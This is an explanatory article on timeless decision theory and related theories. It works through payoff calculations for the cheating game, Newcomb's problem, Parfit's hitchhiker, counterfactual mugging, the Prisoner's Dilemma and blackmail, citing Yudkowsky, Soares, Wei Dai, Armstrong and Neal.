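# Timeless decision theory on punishment and forgiveness between agents that predict each other

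## Why punishment after the fact looks irrational

Timeless decision theory, proposed by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a theory of rational choice for agents whose choices other agents can predict. An agent who follows it chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Its supporters hold that such an agent can keep promises and resist threats without relying on courts or contracts. But the theory also seems to commit the agent to punishing those who have wronged it, even when the punishment leaves the agent worse off and can no longer do any good. Economists and philosophers were arguing about this kind of punishment decades earlier, mostly using game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do.

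Two agents, A and B, meet once to make a deal. A moves first and either deals fairly or cheats. If A deals fairly, each gets 2 and the game ends. If A cheats, A gets 3 and B gets 0. B can then forgive, which leaves those payoffs as they are, or punish, which takes 4 from A and 1 from B and leaves both at −1.

The payoffs cover everything that A and B care about, which is the standard reading of payoffs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. People often punish cheats out of anger, or because they would be ashamed to let the matter go, but those motives can't explain why B would punish in the cheating game, where B gains nothing from punishing and loses 1. If B got 1.5 units of satisfaction from revenge, B would end up at 0.5 after punishing instead of −1, and this would be a different game with no puzzle in it.

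The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction, which means working out what the player with the last move would do and using the answer to settle the move before it. B moves last. If A has cheated, B gets 0 by forgiving and −1 by punishing, so B forgives. A can work this out too. Cheating will therefore bring A 3, against 2 for fair dealing, so A cheats despite B's power to do 4 units of damage.

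The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and others pointed out a weakness of backward induction in longer games. A player may get a turn only if the opponent has already played irrationally, yet the argument requires that player to assume the opponent will be rational from then on. The cheating game avoids this problem because B moves last and can see that 0 is more than −1 without assuming that A is rational.

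The game can also be described by listing each side's policies, which are its plans for every situation it might meet. A can plan to deal fairly or to cheat. B can plan to punish cheating or to forgive it, and B has such a plan even if A deals fairly and B never uses it. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B would punish cheating | B would forgive cheating |
|---|---|---|
| A deals fairly | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
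| A cheats | −1, −1 | 3, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. "Cheat, forgive" is one, because A would drop from 3 to 2 by dealing fairly and B would drop from 0 to −1 by punishing. "Deal fairly, punish cheating" is another. A would drop from 2 to −1 by cheating, and B would still get 2 by switching to forgiveness, because A doesn't cheat. This second equilibrium doesn't require B to be certain to punish. If B punishes with probability *p*, A averages 3 − 4*p* by cheating, which is no better than the 2 from dealing fairly once *p* reaches one quarter.

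In one equilibrium, then, B's readiness to punish protects B, and B loses nothing by it as long as it works. But this equilibrium rests on a move B would not want to make. The German economist Reinhard Selten devised a test for this in 1965, which Econlib, an online library of economics, describes as a way of winnowing out economically unreasonable equilibria. A Nash equilibrium passes the test, and is called subgame-perfect, if every planned move would still be worth making when the time came to make it. B's plan to punish fails because B would then do better to forgive, so the only equilibrium that passes is "cheat, forgive".

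The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a survey that accompanied that year's economics prize, gives the reason for wanting such a test. Nash equilibrium requires optimal play only along the path the players actually take, so it allows threats and promises that nobody would carry out if the moment arrived.

### The best plan and the best act

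Before the game, B wants to be a punisher, because A deals fairly with a punisher and B then gets 2. After A has cheated, B wants to forgive, even though its preferences have not changed and it has not miscalculated. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan beforehand includes an act that is not best when the time comes to perform it.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the classic treatment, concerns governments. It gives the example of a flood plain on which it would be better for nobody to build. If people knew that the government would never put up dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses stand, protecting them is the best thing to do. Everyone can foresee this, so people build houses and the army's engineers then build the levees. In the terms of the cheating game, the builders cheat and the government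 forgives. Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everybody copy it, but a government known for doing so could expect fewer inventions.

A policymaker who chooses each policy when its time comes ignores how that choice affects earlier behaviour through people's expectations. Kydland and Prescott stress that this happens even though their policymaker takes the whole future into account. In their two-period model, people's first decision *x*₁ depends on the policies of both periods, π₁ and π₂. A policymaker who picks π₂ in the second period treats *x*₁ as given, and so ignores the term ∂*x*₁/∂π₂. The result matches the best overall plan only if that term is zero or if changes in *x*₁ make no difference to the objective. In the cheating game, *x*₁ is A's move and π₂ is B's reply, and B's reason for being a punisher is that A's move depends on B's reply.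 The problem arises even if people can only partly predict policy.

### Bonds and reputations

There are two classical remedies, both of which change the game, and one is binding commitment. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by making its own options worse. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences repeats the standard example of a general who burns the bridges behind his troops so that the enemy knows they will not retreat. Similarly, B could deposit 2 units with a third party, who keeps them if B ever lets cheating go unpunished. Forgiving would then leave B at −2 and punishing would leave B at −1, so B would punish. A sees this and deals fairly, so B collects 2 from the deal and gets the deposit back.

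Collins writes in the course notes *Strategic moves and commitment* that the other side must be able to observe such a move and that it must be irreversible. If A cannot see the bond, B could just as well claim to have posted one without doing so. If B can withdraw the bond after A cheats, B will withdraw it and forgive. Skyrms (2012) opens *Commitment* with an extreme example, the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, which sets off a catastrophic explosion if an enemy attacks or anybody tampers with it. The response to tampering makes the commitment irreversible, but the machine deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet announced that it exists.

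The other remedy is reputation. Schelling observed in 1956 that many agreements hold only because cheating now would destroy later opportunities that are worth more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of four firms that agree to restrict their output of widgets to keep prices high. If one breaks the agreement, the others can undercut it until they wipe out its gain. They lose money doing this, but the loss may be worthwhile if it restores the cartel. If A and B met every week, B could reason about punishment in the same way. B would lose 1 by punishing A this week, but would gain 2 from a single week of fair dealing afterwards.

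That calculation only works if there is a next week. Suppose both sides know which meeting will be the last. B has no reason to punish in that meeting, so A will cheat in it whatever has happened before. Punishing A in the second-to-last meeting therefore gains B nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the first. Schelling hoped that parties with only one bargain to strike could create a future for themselves by dividing the bargain into consecutive pieces, but the same argument would apply if both sides knew which piece was last.

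In a single meeting without enforcement, B has neither remedy, because nobody is there to hold a bond and there is no later deal for a reputation to protect. B can announce that it will punish, but an agent that meant to forgive would have just as much reason to make the same announcement. Game theorists call such an announcement cheap talk, and A can ignore it.

### When A can predict B

Now suppose that before moving, A studies or simulates B well enough to know how B would respond to cheating. Backward induction also predicts B's response, but it does so by assuming that B will choose whatever gives it the highest payoff at the time. Here A doesn't need that assumption, because it can predict what B would actually do. A deals fairly if it foresees punishment, which gives B 2, and cheats if it foresees forgiveness, which gives B 0. B therefore does better as a punisher, even though it has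 posted no bond and has no reputation.

Once A has cheated, B may have no reason to punish it, because A made its forecast before it moved and nothing B does now can change that forecast. Philosophers have argued about a closely related puzzle since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a problem he credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

In Newcomb's problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents it, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Yet agents who take only the opaque box nearly always get $1,000,000, while those who take both nearly always get $1,000.

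The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper showed in 1978 that the two answers come from two ways of calculating expected utility. Under evidential decision theory, the agent weights each outcome by the probability of the relevant state of the world given the act, treating the act as evidence:

V(act) = Σ P(state | act) × u(act, state)

With a predictor who is right 99 times in 100, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent should take one box.

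Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The agent uses the probability that a state *would* hold *if* it performed the act, rather than the probability of the state given the act. In Newcomb's problem, the choice cannot affect the prediction, so the chance that the million is there is the same number *q* for both acts. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, so the agent should take both, whatever *q* is.

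Gibbard and Harper, and later David Lewis, noticed that two people who think alike can pose a Newcomb problem for each other, so none of this requires a predictor with uncanny powers. Suppose the two are in separate rooms, and each can either cooperate or look after themselves. If one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other is cooperating too, but it doesn't cause the other to cooperate.

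Defenders of causal decision theory answer the complaint that their agents end up poor by saying that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them concede that it would be rational to cultivate in advance a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box remains irrational. In the cheating game, this means that B should turn itself into a punisher before A makes its forecast, if B knows how, and should forgive if it has not done so. That may be right, but it does not resolve the conflict between plan and act.

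Evidential decision theory gives B no reason to punish once A has cheated, even though its followers do well in Newcomb's problem. The agent in Newcomb's problem chooses without seeing into the opaque box, whereas B has already seen what A did. The probability that A cheated is 1 whether B punishes or forgives, so B again compares −1 with 0 and forgives. Evidential reasoning would favour punishment only if B settled its policy before learning A's move, when choosing to punish cheating would still be evidence that A would not cheat.

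The two sides disagree, then, about whether B should judge the act in front of it or the policy that A was predicting. If B acts on the policy, the two agents can reach terms by predicting each other's policies, without communication or causal influence. This is called acausal bargaining. In the cheating game, the terms would be 2 each, and A would give up its extra 1 because it predicts that B would punish cheating, so the punishment never takes place. But B may also be able to predict A. If B foresees that A will cheat no matter what it expects from B, "cheat, forgive" is also a possible settlement.

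Timeless decision theory belongs to a family of logical decision theories that favor following the policy. According to the online article *Newcomb's Problem*, their common rule is that an agent decides as though it were choosing the logical output of its decision algorithm. Both B's act and A's forecast of it depend on the output of B's algorithm. It is less clear whether the rule still supports punishment once A has cheated, and its proponents disagreed about exactly this game in 2009.

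## How timeless decision theory keeps promises

A promise can raise the same problem as B's plan to punish. The person who makes it benefits first and has to keep it later, when keeping it can bring no further benefit. An agent that judges each act only by its future effects has no reason to keep such a promise unless somebody can enforce it. An agent that uses timeless decision theory can have a reason, because it holds fewer things fixed when it compares its options.

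### The decision as a node in a graph

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) uses causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. It starts with a case that an ordinary causal graph gets wrong. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has checked every transistor and knows both machines work. She hasn't done the multiplication, but she knows the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168 and thinks the two are equally likely.

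The chance that both screens will show 669,186 is one half. But an ordinary causal graph links the screens only through shared physical causes, such as the factory that made the calculators, and she already knows everything relevant about those. The graph therefore implies that her remaining uncertainty about one screen is independent of her uncertainty about the other, which would make the chance one quarter. Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. The node stands for an arithmetic fact she doesn't know, not for a physical cause of what the screens show.

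He treats decisions in the same way. Suppose an agent's mind runs on a computer, and a predictor copies it at seven o'clock and runs the copy to see what the agent will do at eight. The copy and the agent are then like the two calculators. A predictor may not even need a copy. In the well-known story, the schoolboy Gauss saw that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one by one, and a predictor might likewise work out the result of someone's reasoning by a shorter route.

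The agent's procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of the situation, with a node for the output of the computation that the agent is now carrying out.
2. Draw arrows from that node to the agent's act and to every copy or prediction of it.
3. For each output the agent could give, set the node to that output and work out how likely each outcome would then be. Whatever the arrows from the node don't lead to stays as it was.
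4. Weight the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and give the output with the highest total.

In symbols, the value of an output *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ P(outcome | do(output = *a*)) × u(outcome)

where "do" means that the agent sets the node to *a* instead of merely learning that it has that value. Evidential decision theory has P(outcome | act = *a*) in the same place. Causal decision theory has P(outcome | do(act = *a*)), which sets the physical act and leaves any earlier prediction alone. The theories can therefore agree completely about what is worth having and still disagree about what would happen if the agent chose differently. Yudkowsky describes this core of the procedure in words and puts off the full algorithm, which he thinks needs some further steps.

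In the cheating game, before A has moved, B's node has arrows to both B's reply and A's forecast of that reply. Setting the node to "punish cheating" is therefore worth 2 to B, and setting it to "forgive cheating" is worth 0.

Yudkowsky accuses causal decision theorists of making an exception of themselves. A causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand rounds of Newcomb's problem will confidently predict a full box whenever another player takes only one. On his own turn, he reasons as if his choice had no connection to what is in the box. He can answer that this is the right way to test an act, because if an outside force that the predictor hadn't foreseen made the choice, the player would always be $1,000 richer with two boxes. That is true, but the predictor was predicting the player's own decision, so a player who is deciding is not in the same position as one whose choice is made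 by an outside force.

The later paper *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), in which Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares restated the approach, calls this link *subjunctive dependence*. If two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, if a scribe copies down what a calculator displays, a different display would have led the scribe to write something different. Correlation alone isn't enough. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, painting one green wouldn't change the colour of the other.

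The theory also differs from evidential decision theory on this point. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, against which gum gives some protection. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses. Among everyone else, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers do. Chewing suggests that a person has the gene, so a simple evidential reasoner avoids gum. But deciding to chew has no effect on a person's genes, so a timeless agent chews the gum for its protection.

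### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example of a promise without enforcement comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers to take her to the city if she will give him $1,000 from a cash machine there. He has no way to make her pay once they arrive. But he is good at judging whether people mean what they say, and he will leave her behind if he expects her not to pay. Rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her.

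Let *p* be the probability that the driver predicts her correctly, whichever kind of person she is. If she is someone who pays, he takes her with probability *p*, and she ends up with the value of rescue minus the fare. If she is someone who doesn't pay, he takes her only when he makes a mistake. Counting death in the desert as 0, the two policies are worth

paying: *p* × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 999,000*p*

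not paying: (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000

Paying is the better policy once *p* exceeds about 0.5003, so the driver's predictions need to be only slightly better than chance. In *Functional Decision Theory* he detects lies with 99% accuracy, which makes paying worth $989,010 and not paying worth $10,000. The threshold is low because the fare is small compared with the value of the rescue. If he asked for $500,000, he would have to be right more than two thirds of the time for paying to be the better policy.

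A traveller who follows causal decision theory wants to be someone who pays, but she can predict that she won't. By the time she reaches the cash machine she will be safe, and handing over $1,000 will cause nothing good for her, so she will keep the money. Because she knows this in the desert, she can't sincerely say that she will pay, and the driver sees that she is lying. A more solemn promise wouldn't help, because it wouldn't change her reasons at the cash machine. She would post a bond if she could. An evidential decision theorist has the same problem, because once she is in the city, the news that she is about to lose $1,000 is just bad news.

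A timeless agent in the desert sees the driver's judgement and her own later act as two results of the same computation. If she sets its output to "pay", the driver takes her and she loses $1,000. If she sets it to "don't pay", he almost certainly drives away without her. She decides to pay, and can truthfully tell him that she will.

Many people think it is obvious that the traveller should pay. *Functional Decision Theory* compares her case with Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expected the agent, on seeing both boxes full, to leave the $1,000 in the first. The common view is that an agent who sees two full boxes should take both. Yet the two problems have the same structure, because in each the agent gets a million only if it will predictably give up a thousand afterwards. One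 likely reason people react differently is that refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life, while people feel no such loyalty to the predictor.

The paper gives several arguments for giving up the thousand in both cases. Followers of the older theories would commit themselves to it in advance if they could, and an agent who predictably acts as if committed gets the same benefit without a binding arrangement. An evidential decision theorist would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the full box, which is an odd thing for a rational agent to want. Yudkowsky and Soares give most weight to the argument that agents who give up the thousand do better. They write that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed their theory, whatever theory of rationality that person held.

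Causal decision theorists can answer, as some do in Newcomb's problem, that it is rational to become someone who pays but still irrational to pay. *Functional Decision Theory* counts this against their theory, since a correct theory of rational choice ought to endorse its own use. According to the paper, the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept the consequence and hold that being inconsistent over time can be rational. If they are right, a traveller who had no chance to become such a person beforehand loses out despite being rational.

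The timeless agent pays because the driver's decision to rescue her depended on whether she would. Honesty plays no part in this calculation, so if the driver's decision doesn't depend on whether she will pay, for example because he takes everyone he meets, she will break her word and save the $1,000 unless she also cares about keeping her word.

### What the agent has already seen

The traveller's promise is tested again at the cash machine, because by then she knows that the driver took her. An agent that updates on its observations gives probability 1 to what it has seen before it compares its options. If she does this before setting the node, her rescue is certain under either output, and not paying saves her $1,000. The driver could have foreseen that reasoning too. So she can keep the promise only if she still acts on the comparison she made in the desert, when her rescue was in doubt.

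Timeless decision theory updates on observations, which makes it unreliable in cases where the agent acts after learning how the prediction turned out. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a rule without this step, now known as updateless decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asks the agent to think of itself as a program *S*. It receives an input *X*, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output *Y*. The agent has a list of programs that describe the ways the world might be, and it looks for every place where they run *S* on *X*, or run something logically equivalent. It then chooses the *Y* that maximises

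Σ P<sub>Y</sub>(*E*) × U(*E*)

where *E* is a possible history of all those worlds together and P<sub>Y</sub>(*E*) is its probability if *S* answers *X* with *Y*. Worlds that the agent's observations seem to have ruled out stay in the sum, because its answer may still make a difference in them through somebody's prediction.

In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this result refuses to pay, because it can no longer get the $10,000. An updateless agent compares the two policies across both possible results. With a perfect predictor, refusing is worth nothing and paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, so the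 updateless agent pays. Even with an imperfect predictor, paying is the better policy if it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

This agent still uses evidence. In another of Wei Dai's examples, it has to state the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red, starting with five red balls and five white ones. Its best plan is to say one half at first, four ninths if the first ball was red, and so on, just as an updating agent would. The plan has a separate entry for each thing the agent might see, but the agent judges each entry partly by its effects in worlds where it wouldn't use that entry.

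Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory picked an output for the input it had actually received. Later versions pick the whole policy at once. Functional decision theory gives the same answers in the cases above where the agent sees the outcome first. Agents that follow it leave the $1,000 behind even when they can see the million, because they imagine the contents of the box changing with their decision. This is strange to imagine while looking at the money, and a critic may fairly call it false. The reply is that an accurate predictor would never have shown a full box to an agent that takes both. The same disagreement arises in the cheating game once B has seen A cheat. If B updates on what it has seen, it no longer has the reason to punish that it had beforehand.

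### Two copies and a dilemma

Yudkowsky also applies his theory to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The cheating game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if both sides choose at the same time and neither can punish. If both deal fairly, they get 2 each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets 0, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. A causal decision theorist cheats because cheating adds 1 to its payoff whether or not the other side cheats.

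If the players are exact copies in identical rooms, one computation produces both choices, so either both get 2 or both get 1. A timeless agent therefore deals fairly. Yudkowsky presents this as a formal version of what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. The agent doesn't need to care about its copy or like cooperating.

The players needn't be copies in every respect, since two people may reason alike about a simple game even if they would draw different pictures. Suppose the other player's choice comes from the same computation as the agent's with probability *s*, and is otherwise independent. Dealing fairly gains the agent 1 in the first case and loses it 1 in the second, so it is better only when *s* is above one half, however likely an independent player is to be fair.

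A timeless agent will therefore cheat a saint, or a machine built to deal fairly with everyone, because cheating yields 3 instead of 2 and the agent's decision won't change how either behaves. Soares has complained that people expect timeless agents to be friendly to one another, when they cooperate only if the other's choice depends on theirs.

Even when two agents use the same decision theory, one's choice may not depend on the other's. In the discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, one commenter imagines two people who each design an AI to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, with each program's code hidden from the other. If the designers would defect in their own dilemma, each has a reason to add a line that makes their program defect, even if the rest of it follows timeless decision theory faithfully, because the other program can't see the line or respond to it. Letting each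 program read the other, or predict it well enough to notice the difference, would prevent this.

### Reasoning about impossible outputs

In all of these calculations, the agent must work out what would have happened if its computation had given a different output. This is harder than working out what would have happened if it had rained, because a fixed computation with a fixed input has only one possible output. Supposing otherwise is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and there is no agreed theory of how to reason about them. Decision theory needs a theory of logical counterfactuals to specify what else changes when an agent imagines a different result for a piece of mathematics. *Functional Decision Theory* calls the lack of one the main drawback of functional decision theory compared with causal decision theory.

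The agent can't avoid the impossible supposition by imagining that it had a different decision procedure. Having a different procedure is possible, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem examined the one the agent actually has. To get the right answer, the agent would also have to imagine the predictor treating the old procedure as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

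Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true. An agent also needs only enough of the general theory to work out how a prediction of its decision would change if the decision did. Yudkowsky adds that an agent that is still deciding doesn't know which output it will produce, so it doesn't know which of the worlds it imagines are impossible. He argues that the causal decision theorist does something worse by imagining a world in which the same computation gives two different answers, which is visibly contradictory from the start.

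That is a reasonable defence of the exact copy, but predictors in ordinary life are not exact copies. For a prediction that is only probably right, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc, and that such graphs are not obviously suited to representing relations between pieces of mathematics. *Towards a New Decision Theory* leaves a similar gap, which Wei Dai provisionally fills with an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". In Parfit's problem, we can stipulate that the driver's judgement depends on the traveller's decision. Two strangers who meet have to work out whether one's judgement depends on the other's decision, and neither theory gives them a method for doing so.

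### Predictors who only know your type

Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, defends causal decision theory in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) by considering how somebody could actually stage Newcomb's problem with a more ordinary predictor. The predictor needs only slightly more than 50% accuracy to make causal and evidential decision theory disagree, and it could reach that by sorting people into categories. It would record facts such as age, education and place of birth, find out how people in each category usually choose, and predict that a new participant will do the same.

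Neal argues that a participant in this version should take both boxes. Her choice is evidence about the box only because some unknown common cause, perhaps her schooling, affects both her and the people in the predictor's sample. He also describes an "impersonal" version, in which the predictor makes one prediction for everybody according to what the majority would do. Either every participant finds the million or nobody does, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. The usual argument against two-boxing, that one-boxers end up richer, therefore fails in this version. Neal considers the Prisoner's Dilemma closer to the impersonal version than to the original problem, and concludes that on the usual assumptions the players should defect.

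The same case is also a problem for functional decision theory. If the prediction is based only on a participant's category, it doesn't depend on her own decision, so the theory seems to imply that she should take both boxes too. Its followers would then usually find the opaque box empty, just as causal decision theorists do. The theory's supporters rely heavily on the claim that its followers end up richer, which would be false in this case.

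A supporter can accept the verdict about categories without giving up the theory. *Functional Decision Theory* says that an agent need only predictably take one box to get the million. A participant whom the predictor judges by her schooling can't get it that way, because the box would hold the same amount whatever she decided, so her failure to get it is no evidence that she reasons badly. But this reply makes the theory's advice depend on how the predictor works as well as on how often it is right, and it limits the argument that timeless agents get rich to a narrower class of predictors. The 0.5003 threshold for the hitchhiker therefore holds only for a driver who responds to the traveller's own reasoning. If he is right 60% of the time because people from her town usually pay, his accuracy gives her no reason to pay him.

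At the other extreme, where the predictor is almost always right, Neal agrees that one should take one box. He thinks the predictor can be that accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. The participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to fill it. Causal decision theory therefore also recommends taking one box. By the same reasoning, a causal decision theorist might pay the driver if she thought the cash machine in front of her could be part of his simulation.

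Timeless and causal decision theory still recommend different choices when the predictor follows the agent's reasoning without simulating it. A driver who asks the traveller a few questions and sees how she thinks about promises may be right only 60% of the time. If his accuracy comes from following her reasoning, timeless decision theory gives paying an expected value of $599,400 and not paying $400,000. A causal decision theorist would keep the $1,000 on reaching the city, because she has no reason to suspect that she is a simulation in the driver's head.

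## When refusing a threat pays

Just as the hitchhiker gains because the driver can foresee that she will pay, someone who faces a threat can gain because the threatener foresees that she won't give in. A threat is a conditional intention to harm another person at a loss to oneself, held in order to change what that person does. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, treats it as a game in which the victim complies or resists and the threatener accepts or punishes. Because punishing also harms the threatener, the victim has reason to doubt that he will do it. To overcome that doubt, the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose if he doesn't punish, leave the victim unsure whether punishing would be rational for him, or appear irrational.

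### A blackmailer who predicts her victim

In *Functional Decision Theory*, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it starts. Because she doesn't want to incriminate herself, she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The program then sends the victim a letter with the demand.

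This has the same structure as the cheating game. Starting the program corresponds to cheating, paying corresponds to forgiving, and refusing corresponds to punishing, because refusing hurts both sides. The amounts differ, but each player ranks the outcomes in the same order.

Causal and evidential decision theorists who receive the letter both pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can work this out, so she knows it is safe to start the program.

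A follower of functional decision theory compares two possible outputs of the computation that determines how she responds to such a letter. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, and she loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees this and doesn't start the program, so she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, even after receiving a letter. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, though, no one who would refuse ever receives one.

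### Threats that come anyway

Real blackmailers make mistakes, and some don't try to predict their victims at all. Suppose that a share *u* of the threats a payer receives would have come whatever she was going to do. A refuser avoids all the others, but each threat that still reaches her costs her $1,000,000. For every threat that a payer would face, the average losses are

paying: 1,000

refusing: *u* × 1,000,000

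Refusing is better only while *u* is below 0.1%. In the paper's example, the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, so refusing costs $900 on average and the agent refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but this must be a slip for 0.11%, since refusing would cost $110 on average at 0.011% and $1,100 at 0.11%.

Refusing is the better policy only if this blackmailer is right about refusers more than 999 times in 1,000, because refusing risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000. In the hitchhiker case, the driver had to be right only slightly more than half the time.

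If the demand is *d* and the harm is *h*, refusing is better while *u* is less than *d*/*h*. When the harm is $1,000,000, a demand for $500,000 is worth refusing even if almost half of such threats would come anyway, but a demand for $1 is worth refusing only if fewer than one in a million would. If 5% of threats come regardless, an agent who follows the formula will pay any demand below $50,000, so a blackmailer who predicts the agent can ask for $49,000 and expect to get it.

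The formula assumes that every blackmailer who could threaten a payer does so. More generally, let *r* be the chance that a payer receives a threat and *f* the chance that a refuser does. Refusing is then better when

*f* × *h* < *r* × *d*

If a threatener ignores the agent's policy, *f* equals *r*, and the agent should pay any demand smaller than the harm. A responsive threatener changes her behaviour based on what she predicts, which makes *f* smaller than *r*. But if *r* is only 10%, *f* must be below 0.01% for the agent to do better by refusing a $1,000 demand backed by a threat of a $1,000,000 loss.

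Timeless decision theory alone therefore doesn't imply that an agent should never give in to threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of how threats work, says an agent should refuse if refusing makes it sufficiently less likely that anyone threatens her. Anyone who recommends refusing every threat must also make the factual claim that nearly all threateners pay attention to their victims' policies.

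Another, more ordinary reason to refuse is that paying encourages further demands. If one payment led on average to nine more of the same size, giving in would cost $10,000 and the threshold for *u* would rise to 1%. A causal decision theorist can also accept this reason, because the extra demands lie in the future. The reason disappears when the victim knows that this threat is the last she will face, and those are the cases where the theories disagree.

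### The baron and the countess

In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer studies the victim's policy and adjusts to it. *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a case in which the victim adjusts instead, using a model that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. A baron and a countess have had an affair, and the baron can reveal it or keep silent. If he reveals it, each of them loses 100 units. The countess can pay him 10 units.

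The countess has two tactics, to pay or not to pay. The baron moves after her and can make his response depend on what she does, so he has four tactics. The table lists the baron's payoff first.

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Keep silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
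| Not a word | Keep silent | Keep silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Keep silent | Reveal | Pay | 10, −10 |

Each side has to predict the other, which could create an endless loop of the baron modelling the countess modelling the baron. Armstrong avoids the loop by writing the two as programs that can read each other's code. For each of his four tactics, the baron's program runs the countess's program on the assumption that she knows he has chosen that tactic, and records the result. The countess's program runs the baron's only to find out which tactic he has chosen, then treats that tactic as fixed and looks for the best reply. The baron's program finds that blackmail gives him 10, so he chooses it and she pays.

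He never expects to carry out the threat, so it doesn't matter to him how much doing so would hurt him. He could equally well threaten to reveal the affair and then burn down his own palace, as Armstrong points out.

The baron wins because he considers how the countess will reply when he chooses, while she treats his choice as settled. Armstrong uses Yudkowsky's term for this, a "superior epistemic vantage". The baron and the countess can't both have it, because if she were also choosing a tactic that depended on his, he would be wrong to assume that she took his tactic as given.

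In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky objected that the model shows only that a blackmailer can exploit a countess designed this way. She could instead decide not to pay, whatever the baron does. The baron's program would then find that blackmail gives him −100 and silence gives him 0, so he would keep silent, and she would end up with 0 instead of −10. Yudkowsky thought the most likely resolution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". Another participant replied that nobody yet had a decision algorithm that reliably did this.

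The result depends on whose policy the other side takes as given. Yudkowsky and Soares give the victim this advantage by stipulating that the blackmailer predicts her policy and acts on the prediction, while Armstrong's model gives it to the baron. Timeless decision theory doesn't determine who has it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious winner even when two agents can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener may foresee a refusal and give up, but it is just as plausible that he verifiably commits to the threat and the victim foresees this and gives in. The paper also reports an argument that the worse predictor may have the advantage, because the better predictor can see the other side's commitment and has to adapt to it.

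To follow Yudkowsky's slogan, an agent must also be able to tell a threat from an offer. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* describes blackmail as leaving the victim with only options that are worse for her than some default, but it can be hard to say what the default is. In *Factors of extortion scenarios* it is roughly what the other party would have done if it were only pursuing its own interests. By that standard, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion, since a pure egoist wouldn't help. A timeless agent can partly avoid this problem by asking how her policy affects the proposals she receives and whether she wants more of them, since accepting good trades or giving in to blackmail attracts more of the same.

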